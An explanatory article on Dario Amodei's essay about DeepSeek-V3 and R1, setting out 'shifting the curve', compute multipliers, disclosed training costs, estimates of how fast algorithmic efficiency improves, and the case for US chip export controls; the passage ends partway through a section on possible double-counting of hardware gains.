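# "Shifting the curve": Dario Amodei's argument about falling AI costs, DeepSeek and chip export controls

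## What Amodei meant by shifting the curve

"Shifting the curve" is Dario Amodei's name for the efficiency gains, large and small, that let AI developers reach a given level of performance for less money. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, used the phrase in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025. He argued that DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model that was strikingly cheap to train, cost about what one would expect from the long-running fall in costs. He concluded that US limits on chip sales to China still made sense.

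### The occasion

DeepSeek, an AI laboratory that belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its large language model V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), released with the model, gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which later became famous as "$6 million". DeepSeek calculated it from 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This is a final-run cost, which covers only the training run that produced the model and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

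US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and the US government extended them to cover the chip in October 2023.

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model from the US company OpenAI, and let anyone download R1 and build on it commercially.

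A week later, on Monday 27 January, investors sold AI stocks. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that Nvidia's share price fell 17%, the Nasdaq index fell more than 3%, and shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell over 19%. Nvidia's loss was the largest one-day loss of value by any US company, according to NBC DFW. The cost figure in circulation was "under $6 million", which McKenna put at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of developing o1. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions that week in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, objected that people were confusing the computing bill for V3 with the full cost of creating R1.

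Investors seem to have reasoned that if such a good model cost so little, the world would need fewer chips than Nvidia's share price reflected. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, wrote that markets had decided "somewhat prematurely" that DeepSeek broke the scaling law. In an essay published two days after the crash, Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's stock "baffling" and explained why by describing three "dynamics" of AI development.

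### Scaling laws

A model's performance improves smoothly as its developer spends more on training it. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this regularity, when they still worked at OpenAI. The essay illustrates it with round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. These are made-up figures for a real pattern, in which each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same step up. As a formula:

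score (in %) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(training cost in millions of dollars)

That line is a scaling curve, which shows how well a model performs depending on how much a developer spends to train it, at one moment in time. From 2020 to 2023, developers spent most of their training money on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, largely from the internet.

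### Shifting the curve

The scaling curve shifts because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same money, such as a change to the model's architecture, a better way of running it on the hardware, or a new generation of chips. Amodei measures each gain as a "compute multiplier". A 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million, and that of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million.

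Amodei had used the term "compute multiplier" well before DeepSeek became famous. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) took it from two of his interviews that year and defined it a little more strictly than he did, counting a discovery only if it improves efficiency at every model size. A 20% gain is then like having 20% more chips. In both interviews Amodei was talking about security, because he regarded Anthropic's own multipliers as some of its most valuable secrets. Outsiders therefore see only part of the progress, and a company that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does, can look more inventive than rivals that made similar discoveries and kept them secret.

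Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers. Small ones (about 1.2x) are frequent, medium ones (about 2x) turn up sometimes, and very large ones (about 10x) come once in a while. He guessed that costs were falling by about 4x a year in total, and at that rate a multiplier of any size can be expressed as the time ordinary progress would take to match it.

| Compute multiplier | How often, according to Amodei | Cost of the 40% model | Equivalent time at 4x a year |
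|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | $10 million | – |
| 1.2x | frequently | $8.3 million | about 7 weeks |
| 2x | sometimes | $5 million | 6 months |
| 10x | every once in a while | $1 million | about 20 months |

One 2x gain and four 1.2x gains multiply to 4.1x, so a year of progress at the usual pace doesn't require a spectacular discovery.

V3 is an example of such gains. It uses a "mixture of experts" design. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, or fragment of text, which keeps the computation per token low. A compression method shrinks the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results about the text so far. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit number format and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data travelled between them. Amodei singled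 out the work on the cache and the mixture of experts as particularly innovative, though DeepSeek had tried both designs in its previous model, V2, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3's low cost came from several improvements, some of them a generation old, which is how Amodei describes progress in the field generally.

Amodei argues that companies spend more on training as it becomes more efficient, because a more capable system is so valuable that they put the whole saving into a better model and keep increasing their budgets. On the illustrative curve, a lab with $10 million to spend gets a 40% model today. After a 4x shift, the same $10 million buys a 52% model, and the 60% model costs $25 million instead of $100 million. A lab that could never have justified spending $100 million may well find $25 million. The argument holds only while buyers will pay for extra capability.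 CSIS gives the same explanation for why US laboratories kept building ever larger data centres as efficiency improved, though it quotes Amodei as its source.

### Shifting the paradigm

Occasionally, developers change what they scale up. In 2024 several companies began serious work on reinforcement learning for reasoning, a second training stage after pretraining. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. For R1, the developers first trained V3's pretrained base on a few thousand examples of readable, human-style reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

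Unlike a compute multiplier, which makes an existing kind of training cheaper, a new paradigm adds another kind of training to spend money on. It has its own scaling curve, and every company starts near the bottom. According to Amodei, raising the budget for the reasoning stage from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought "huge gains". Any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that, so for a while several could produce good reasoning models. He called this phase a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly, once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions on the reasoning stage. Aiden McLaughlin, one of the commentators in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, compared the moment to a sharp bend on a racetrack, where all the cars brake and look level before the ones with big engines pull away on the straight.

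This is why Amodei found R1, the model that set off the panic, "much less interesting" as engineering than V3. R1 largely reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1, when doing so was cheap. His view of reasoning training as another scaling curve has changed little since. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning now showed the same scaling as pretraining on many kinds of tasks, not only mathematics contests.

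### Two curves and a common misreading

Amodei calls V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", but in the same part of the essay he credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations". The first remark sounds like a denial that DeepSeek had moved the curve if only breakthroughs can do so. Many readers understand "shifting the curve" that way, and contrast it with a model that is merely "on the curve". Similar usage was common that week. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs bend the curve of performance against computation, while scaling moves further along it. Brown's main point was that the two go together, and Amodei would agree.

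The two statements are compatible because they concern different curves. A scaling curve plots performance against money spent at a fixed date. A cost-reduction curve shows how the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as the 40% level, changes from year to year. Each compute multiplier shifts the scaling curve, and the cost-reduction curve shows the cumulative effect of those shifts. A model can therefore be in line with the cost-reduction trend and still reflect a substantial shift in the scaling curve.

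In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $2.5 million to train a model that solves 40% of the coding tasks. A year earlier, training a model with the same score would have cost $10 million.

On the scaling diagram, the new model lies well away from last year's curve. Spending $2.5 million with last year's methods would have produced a score of about 28%. The lab has reached 40% because its own discoveries and those it took from others have shifted the curve by a factor of four.

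On the cost-reduction diagram, the same model is exactly on trend. The 40% level cost $10 million a year ago and costs have been falling by 4x a year, so the trend predicts a cost of $2.5 million now, which is what the model cost.

If the lab had needed only $250,000, the cost of reaching the 40% level would have fallen 40-fold in a year. That drop takes about 32 months at the usual rate, so the model would deserve to be called a unique breakthrough. If the lab had needed $5 million, it would still have shifted the scaling curve by 2x, but it would have fallen behind the trend. The pace of the shift therefore separates a breakthrough from an expected model. Whether V3 kept to the usual pace depends on what the older US models cost, how V3 compares with them in quality, and how fast costs really fall each year.

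The curve simplifies reality in at least two ways. First, as Amodei concedes, models have different strengths, and a single performance axis is a crude average that hides, for example, how much better he thought Claude was at practical coding. Second, his 2x multiplier halves the cost of both the $10 million model and the $100 million model, so the whole curve slides sideways without changing its slope. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws the same picture but questions it, since some improvements may save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, no single multiplier describes the gain, and a lab with few chips benefits less from the same idea than a lab with many.

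CSIS agreed with Amodei's central claim. It called DeepSeek's results "expected performance breakthroughs, not shocking ones", and took its figures for the trend from the research group Epoch AI rather than from Anthropic. It compared the situation to Moore's law, the decades-old tendency of computer chips to double in performance for the same money about every two years. Engineers could predict the doubling with some confidence without knowing which company would achieve it. CSIS was surprised that this time the company was Chinese, and Amodei likewise thought that this had never happened before and was "geopolitically significant".

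Amodei argued that cheaper training was no reason to lift the export controls and made them more important. Companies would put every saving into stronger models, he reasoned, and the most powerful systems would still need millions of chips. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still asking Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China.

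Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found much of Amodei's reasoning sound but pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model of its own yet and so stood to gain from playing down R1. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, observed that Amodei never mentioned that DeepSeek gives away its models' weights, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was doing.

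## What the disclosed costs show about DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure but objected that people compared it with the wrong things. The figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which splits the 2.788 million chip-hours into pretraining (2.664 million), extending the length of text V3 can handle (119,000) and final fine-tuning (5,000). Pretraining therefore makes up about 96% of the cost. DeepSeek did it on 2,048 H800 chips in just under two months.

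At $3 an hour instead of the assumed $2, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The total also leaves out the earlier research and the cost of building a model from the R1 series that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computation. Outsiders can check part of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens would require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips could have done roughly that many in 55 days at about 23% of their theoretical peak speed, which is not a demanding rate. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the computation and performs much worse, a difference Epoch AI attributed to V3's better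 architecture. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm its size, but as Amodei pointed out, nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the number of tokens.

### Where the savings came from

Mixture of experts, one of the two pieces of engineering that Amodei singled out, mainly saves computation. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. One extra expert processes every token, and the rest are not used for that token. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

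The method is hard to get right because a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance in the training objective, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided this by adjusting each expert's routing score after every training step, lowering it slightly for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts receive a token, not how much their outputs count. The experts also sit on different machines, and moving data between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and avoided most of the remaining delay by calculating during the transfers.

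The compressed key-value cache saves memory. When a model writes, it looks back at every earlier token, and to avoid repeating work it stores a "key" (which helps it judge whether the token is relevant) and a "value" (the content to pass on). V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each would normally need its own keys and values. V3 stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers per layer instead, plus 64 numbers that carry information about position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. At two bytes a number, that comes to

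(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

which agrees with the figure in *How DeepSeek Did It*. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes.

The smaller cache matters mostly when people use the model, so it explains V3's low running costs better than its low training cost. DeepSeek compressed the cache to make the model efficient to use, and adopted the mixture of experts to make training economical. The smaller cache probably helped in training R1, though, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text.

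### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei calculated that if costs fall by 4x a year, a lab should have been able to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o by early 2025 for a third or a quarter of the original cost. He also considered V3 worse than those models, "let's say by ~2x on the scaling curve", so a model of its quality would have cost half as much even with the older methods. Together, these two factors would make a model about 8x cheaper, which he said would still be "totally normal". He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

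Amodei didn't calculate the ratio himself because he wouldn't reveal exactly what Sonnet cost, saying only that it was "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 times as much as V3. At $30 million the ratio is 5.4, and at $40 million it is 7.2. All three ratios are below 8, so by this test V3 was, if anything, a little expensive.

But the 8x allows for a full year of progress, and elsewhere in the essay Amodei described Sonnet as only 7 to 10 months older than V3. The expected ratio is then

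2 × 4^(months ÷ 12)

which gives about 4.5 for 7 months and 6.3 for 10. This makes the verdict much closer, and it depends on numbers that nobody outside Anthropic has.

| Assumed cost of Sonnet | Sonnet's cost ÷ V3's cost | Trend predicts 8 (a year, 2x penalty) | Trend predicts 4.5–6.3 (7–10 months, 2x penalty) | Trend predicts 2.2–3.2 (7–10 months, no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | V3 behind trend | V3 behind trend | V3 ahead of trend |
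| $30 million | 5.4 | V3 behind trend | V3 on trend | V3 ahead of trend |
| $40 million | 7.2 | V3 slightly behind trend | V3 ahead of trend | V3 ahead of trend |

With the 2x penalty, V3 was at most about four months ahead of the trend. Without it, V3 was ahead at every price in the table, by up to ten months. Amodei's "probably not even that" was therefore too confident, though even a ten-month lead would be well short of the revolution that investors imagined. If the trend were slower than 4x a year, V3 would look better still.

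So the penalty matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Amodei gave no derivation for it. He called it "quite generous" to DeepSeek. Test scores that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* are mixed:

| Test | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
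| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

Some penalty seems fair when comparing V3 with Sonnet, especially as V3's mathematics score is probably due in part to reasoning it learned from the R1 series. A penalty seems harder to justify against GPT-4o, which V3 beat on most of these tests. That comparison would favor DeepSeek more, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training cost.

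There is also some doubt about which Sonnet Amodei meant. *Anthropic CEO* objected that the model he praised for coding was the updated Sonnet, informally "3.6", not the original, which was 7 to 10 months older than V3. The table above also uses the October 2024 update. Comparing V3's quality with the newer model and its cost with the older one makes DeepSeek look worse on both counts. The essay gives no separate cost or training date for the update, so the size of the error is unknown.

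Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison for V3 because Meta disclosed its training time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts it at 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which are better than V3's H800s, for performance comparable to V3's or worse. That is 11 times V3's chip-hours. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, made the same comparison and thought V3 would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering" if it held up in further testing. If costs fall 4x a year, an 11-fold reduction should take about 21 months, but Meta had released Llama only five months before V3.

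On this comparison, V3 does look like a breakthrough. The best reply for Amodei is that Llama was expensive for its quality. At $2 an hour, it would have cost about $62 million, more than Sonnet on any of the assumptions above, yet it seems to have been the weaker model, since V3 clearly beat Llama and only roughly matched Sonnet. If so, much of the 11x reflects how far Meta was behind the best methods. However, that reply relies on Anthropic's own claim about Sonnet's cost, and Amodei's case would be much stronger if he had published the figure.

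### The cost of a run and the cost of a company

Amodei also rejected the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. The $6 million is the cost of the final training run, while the billions include everything those companies spend on chips, staff and research.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI tried to estimate the missing costs in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects. Laboratories normally test ideas on thousands of small models before a large run. His own team, for example, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3. He thought the pretraining experiments for V3 probably took 2 to 4 times the reported computation, which would add roughly $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. V3's paper lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could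 easily exceed $10 million a year. Lambert put the cost of a year of DeepSeek's operations closer to $500 million, though he said he knew little about business costs in China.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. V3's 2,048 chips would be about 4% of that total fleet. Amodei relied on the same reporting, which he said he couldn't confirm. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major US companies had only 2 to 3 times as many.

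It is easy to read too much into the 50,000-chip figure. DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading. If only 20,000 are H800s and H100s, the rest must be H20s, which are weaker for training. Patel and colleagues described many of the H20s as still on order. Lambert cited outside estimates equivalent to between 20,000 and 50,000 A100s, an older chip.

The companies' statements do little to establish which chips DeepSeek had. Nvidia told Reuters that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, while US officials said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, according to CTV News. DeepSeek later acknowledged owning A100s. Even if Nvidia is right, removing all the H100s from the estimate still leaves DeepSeek with many times more chips than it used for V3.

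This gap between the cost of a training run and a company's total spending is normal. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs took a minority of research computing at all three companies it studied, which included the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. V3's training run was perhaps 4 to 7 times cheaper than Sonnet's, and DeepSeek's chip fleet was perhaps 2 to 3 times smaller than those of its US rivals. Both ratios are far below the hundreds or thousands implied by comparing "$6 million against billions".

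### What R1 added to the bill

Amodei wrote that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". He was guessing, because DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gave no cost. Patel and colleagues argued instead that reinforcement learning on this scale needs a lot of computation, and that DeepSeek had withheld the cost because it would show how many chips the company really had. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported an estimate by Zvi Mowshowitz that developing R1 had cost from the low millions to about $10 million.

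DeepSeek published the number in September 2025, in supplementary material to the paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in *Nature*. The total was $294,000, again at $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
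| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |

CTV News reported that R1 cost $294,000 and trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. The 80 hours cover only the last row of DeepSeek's cost table, and R1-Zero took another 198 hours. More importantly, the $294,000 excludes the cost of the V3 base model on which R1 was built. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that cost at roughly $6 million. Including it brings the final-run cost of R1 to about $5.9 million. The table also omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters.

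Amodei guessed well, since the reasoning stages added only about 5% to the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues' suspicion can be correct only if the uncounted experiments were far larger than the final runs, or if DeepSeek's figures are wrong. Mowshowitz's estimate could still be right, because he was trying to count the cost of all development.

His claim that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 also holds up fairly well. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against 79.2% for o1. R1 trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.7%) and on one of the coding tests, Aider (53.3% to 61.7%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from China.

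Replicating a model costs less than developing the original, partly because someone else has already paid for the failed attempts. OpenAI had worked towards o1 for years. Second Thoughts quoted the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that o1 had removed most of the difficulty by proving that the approach worked, and that hints about dead ends had leaked out through conversations in San Francisco. Second Thoughts still found it puzzling that richer companies hadn't released reasoning models sooner if reasoning was so cheap to add. It suggested that several of them had comparable models internally and were in less of a hurry. That explanation would fit Amodei's idea of a crossover point, but it rests largely on rumour.

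DeepSeek might also have saved money by training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, as people at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they accepted that V3's web data would contain some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but he told *Scientific American* that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed them. Amodei took no position on the question.

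### The model Amodei left out

The essay never mentions R1-Zero, which accounts for most of the $294,000. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published an analysis on the same day as the essay and called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck".

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on V3's base model, without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Software checked the final answers, or ran the code against tests, and also rewarded the required format. The training method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

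advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. More traditional methods estimate how good an attempt is with a separate model, often about as large as the one being trained. Comparing attempts within a group saves the compute that model would need.

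Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work without being given examples of either. But it mixed Chinese and English, its answers were hard to read, and it was poor at general writing and following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix those problems. R1 was a much better product, but R1-Zero still scored higher on GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%) and on China's national high-school mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%).

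R1-Zero fits Amodei's argument about cost. Training a strong reasoner from an existing base model for $202,000 is just what he meant by a crossover point, and doing without human examples lowers the cost further. But R1-Zero weakens his remark that R1 was "much less interesting" than V3 as innovation. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had already found the same thing, while DeepSeek gave other researchers a recipe they could use. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

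## How fast costs fall: statistics, experiments and prices

Amodei's rate of 4x a year was a guess. He started from 1.68x, a figure his team at OpenAI had published in 2020, and thought the pace had probably "sped up significantly since". Researchers still disagree about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled the automation of AI research and found that sources disagreed more about this rate than about any other input. The estimates differ partly because some researchers count the computation needed to train a model and others track the price of using one.

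### Estimates from past models

The 1.68x matches the result of Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, and trained later designs until each was as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months:

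2^(12 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.68x a year

This rate is for image classifiers. For machine translation, the same paper found a 61-fold fall in three years, or about 3.9x a year. That is almost exactly Amodei's later guess, but it comes from comparing just two systems. The AlexNet result is also sensitive to the choice of baseline. AlexNet's training ran through the data 90 times, but 62 would have given nearly the same accuracy, and the gain measured against that shorter run would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also left out gains from better chips and better use of them, and they believed their method understated progress because it doesn't count the ideas that first made a capability possible.

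Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, turned to language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard collections of text. Their statistical model assumes that a model's error depends on its size and its training data, and that better methods make both go further every year:

error = A ÷ (effective size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

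effective size = parameters × e^(a × years), effective data = training text × e^(b × years)

Fitting the constants to the 231 models implies that the computation needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, a 2.8x gain a year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3x to 1.8x a year). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly the same range, 2x to 6x, from a 2024 study. Amodei's 4x falls within that range, but the estimate covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

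The method also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote for Epoch AI that this is "clearly false", and that correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different yardstick. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models and related it to training computation:

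capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x a year. But the estimate of k is based on just twelve Llama models. Using only Llama 2 gives 4x a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

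### Catching up is faster than leading

Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, as DeepSeek's replication of o1 suggests. Catch-up progress is how fast the cost of matching falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the strongest models when computation stays the same. It's harder to measure because nobody trains an enormous model with outdated methods just for comparison.

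V3 was catching up with Sonnet and GPT-4o, so catch-up progress is a better basis for judging it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate far above 4x. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, the analysis drew a line through the models that had set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation. Between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed fell 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

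Some of the individual trend lines are absurd, including one in which the computation needed to reach a capability level seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. Ho explained in his article for Epoch AI how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million. Critics suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high average. That objection failed, because removing both lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The median deserves more trust than the average.

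There are other reasons to think 16x is too high for judging V3. Many of the later models reason at length before answering, so they need less training partly because they do more computation for each answer. V3 doesn't do this to the same extent. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. And DeepSeek's models are among those used to estimate the trend, so judging DeepSeek against it is slightly circular. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he said the guess might change from day to day.

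### Experiments find a few big jumps

All these estimates infer progress from models that companies happened to build. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested inventions directly to find out which ones had produced that gain.

They began with a small Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. They swapped out its modern components one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than 2x. All the changes together, including the move to Transformers from the older LSTM architecture, made training only 7.9x more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. This complicates Amodei's way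 of combining gains, because two 2x compute multipliers don't necessarily make 4x.

The team then trained both architectures at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9x less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29x less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, this trend implies a 352x gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by about 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it.

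Progress of this kind comes in jumps, and its yearly rate depends on the baseline design. A series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design becomes 63% more efficient a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with size. The same series shows no improvement when measured against ordinary Transformers, since its advantage over them stays at about 2x. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab also tied progress to scale, reporting in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

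These results cast some doubt on the idea that V3 was "an expected point" on a steady curve. V3's rivals had adopted Transformers long before 2024, so that change can't explain why V3 was cheaper than Sonnet. If architecture alone explained the difference, a 4x gain in one year would be remarkable.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and covered nothing after 2023, so their study leaves out most of what DeepSeek did. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 23,000 times fewer than V3, and their main result depends on extrapolating a long way from there. Ho suspects that most of the gains come from better data. V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10x a year its methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe when the two designs are fairly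 similar. Distillation shows how much data can help. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the computation. V3's fine-tuning also relied on distillation.

### Did Amodei count hardware twice?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argued that Amodei's figure of 4x a year is too high for algorithms alone. At that rate, improvements would have compounded to 16,000x over the roughly seven years Amodei had worked on language models. Apart from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, Byrnes could find less than 10x improvement in the core methods since 2018, or about 30% a year.

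He suspected double-counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their top speed. It buys many more, the extra traffic between them cuts that to 40%, and clever engineering brings it back to 60%. The engineers may call this a 1.5x multiplier, but the company has only regained its earlier efficiency. Anyone who multiplies that 1.5x by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice. A similar problem arises when a new chip supports a more compact number format and engineers adapt the training to it. The saving could count as a hardware gain or a software gain, but not both.

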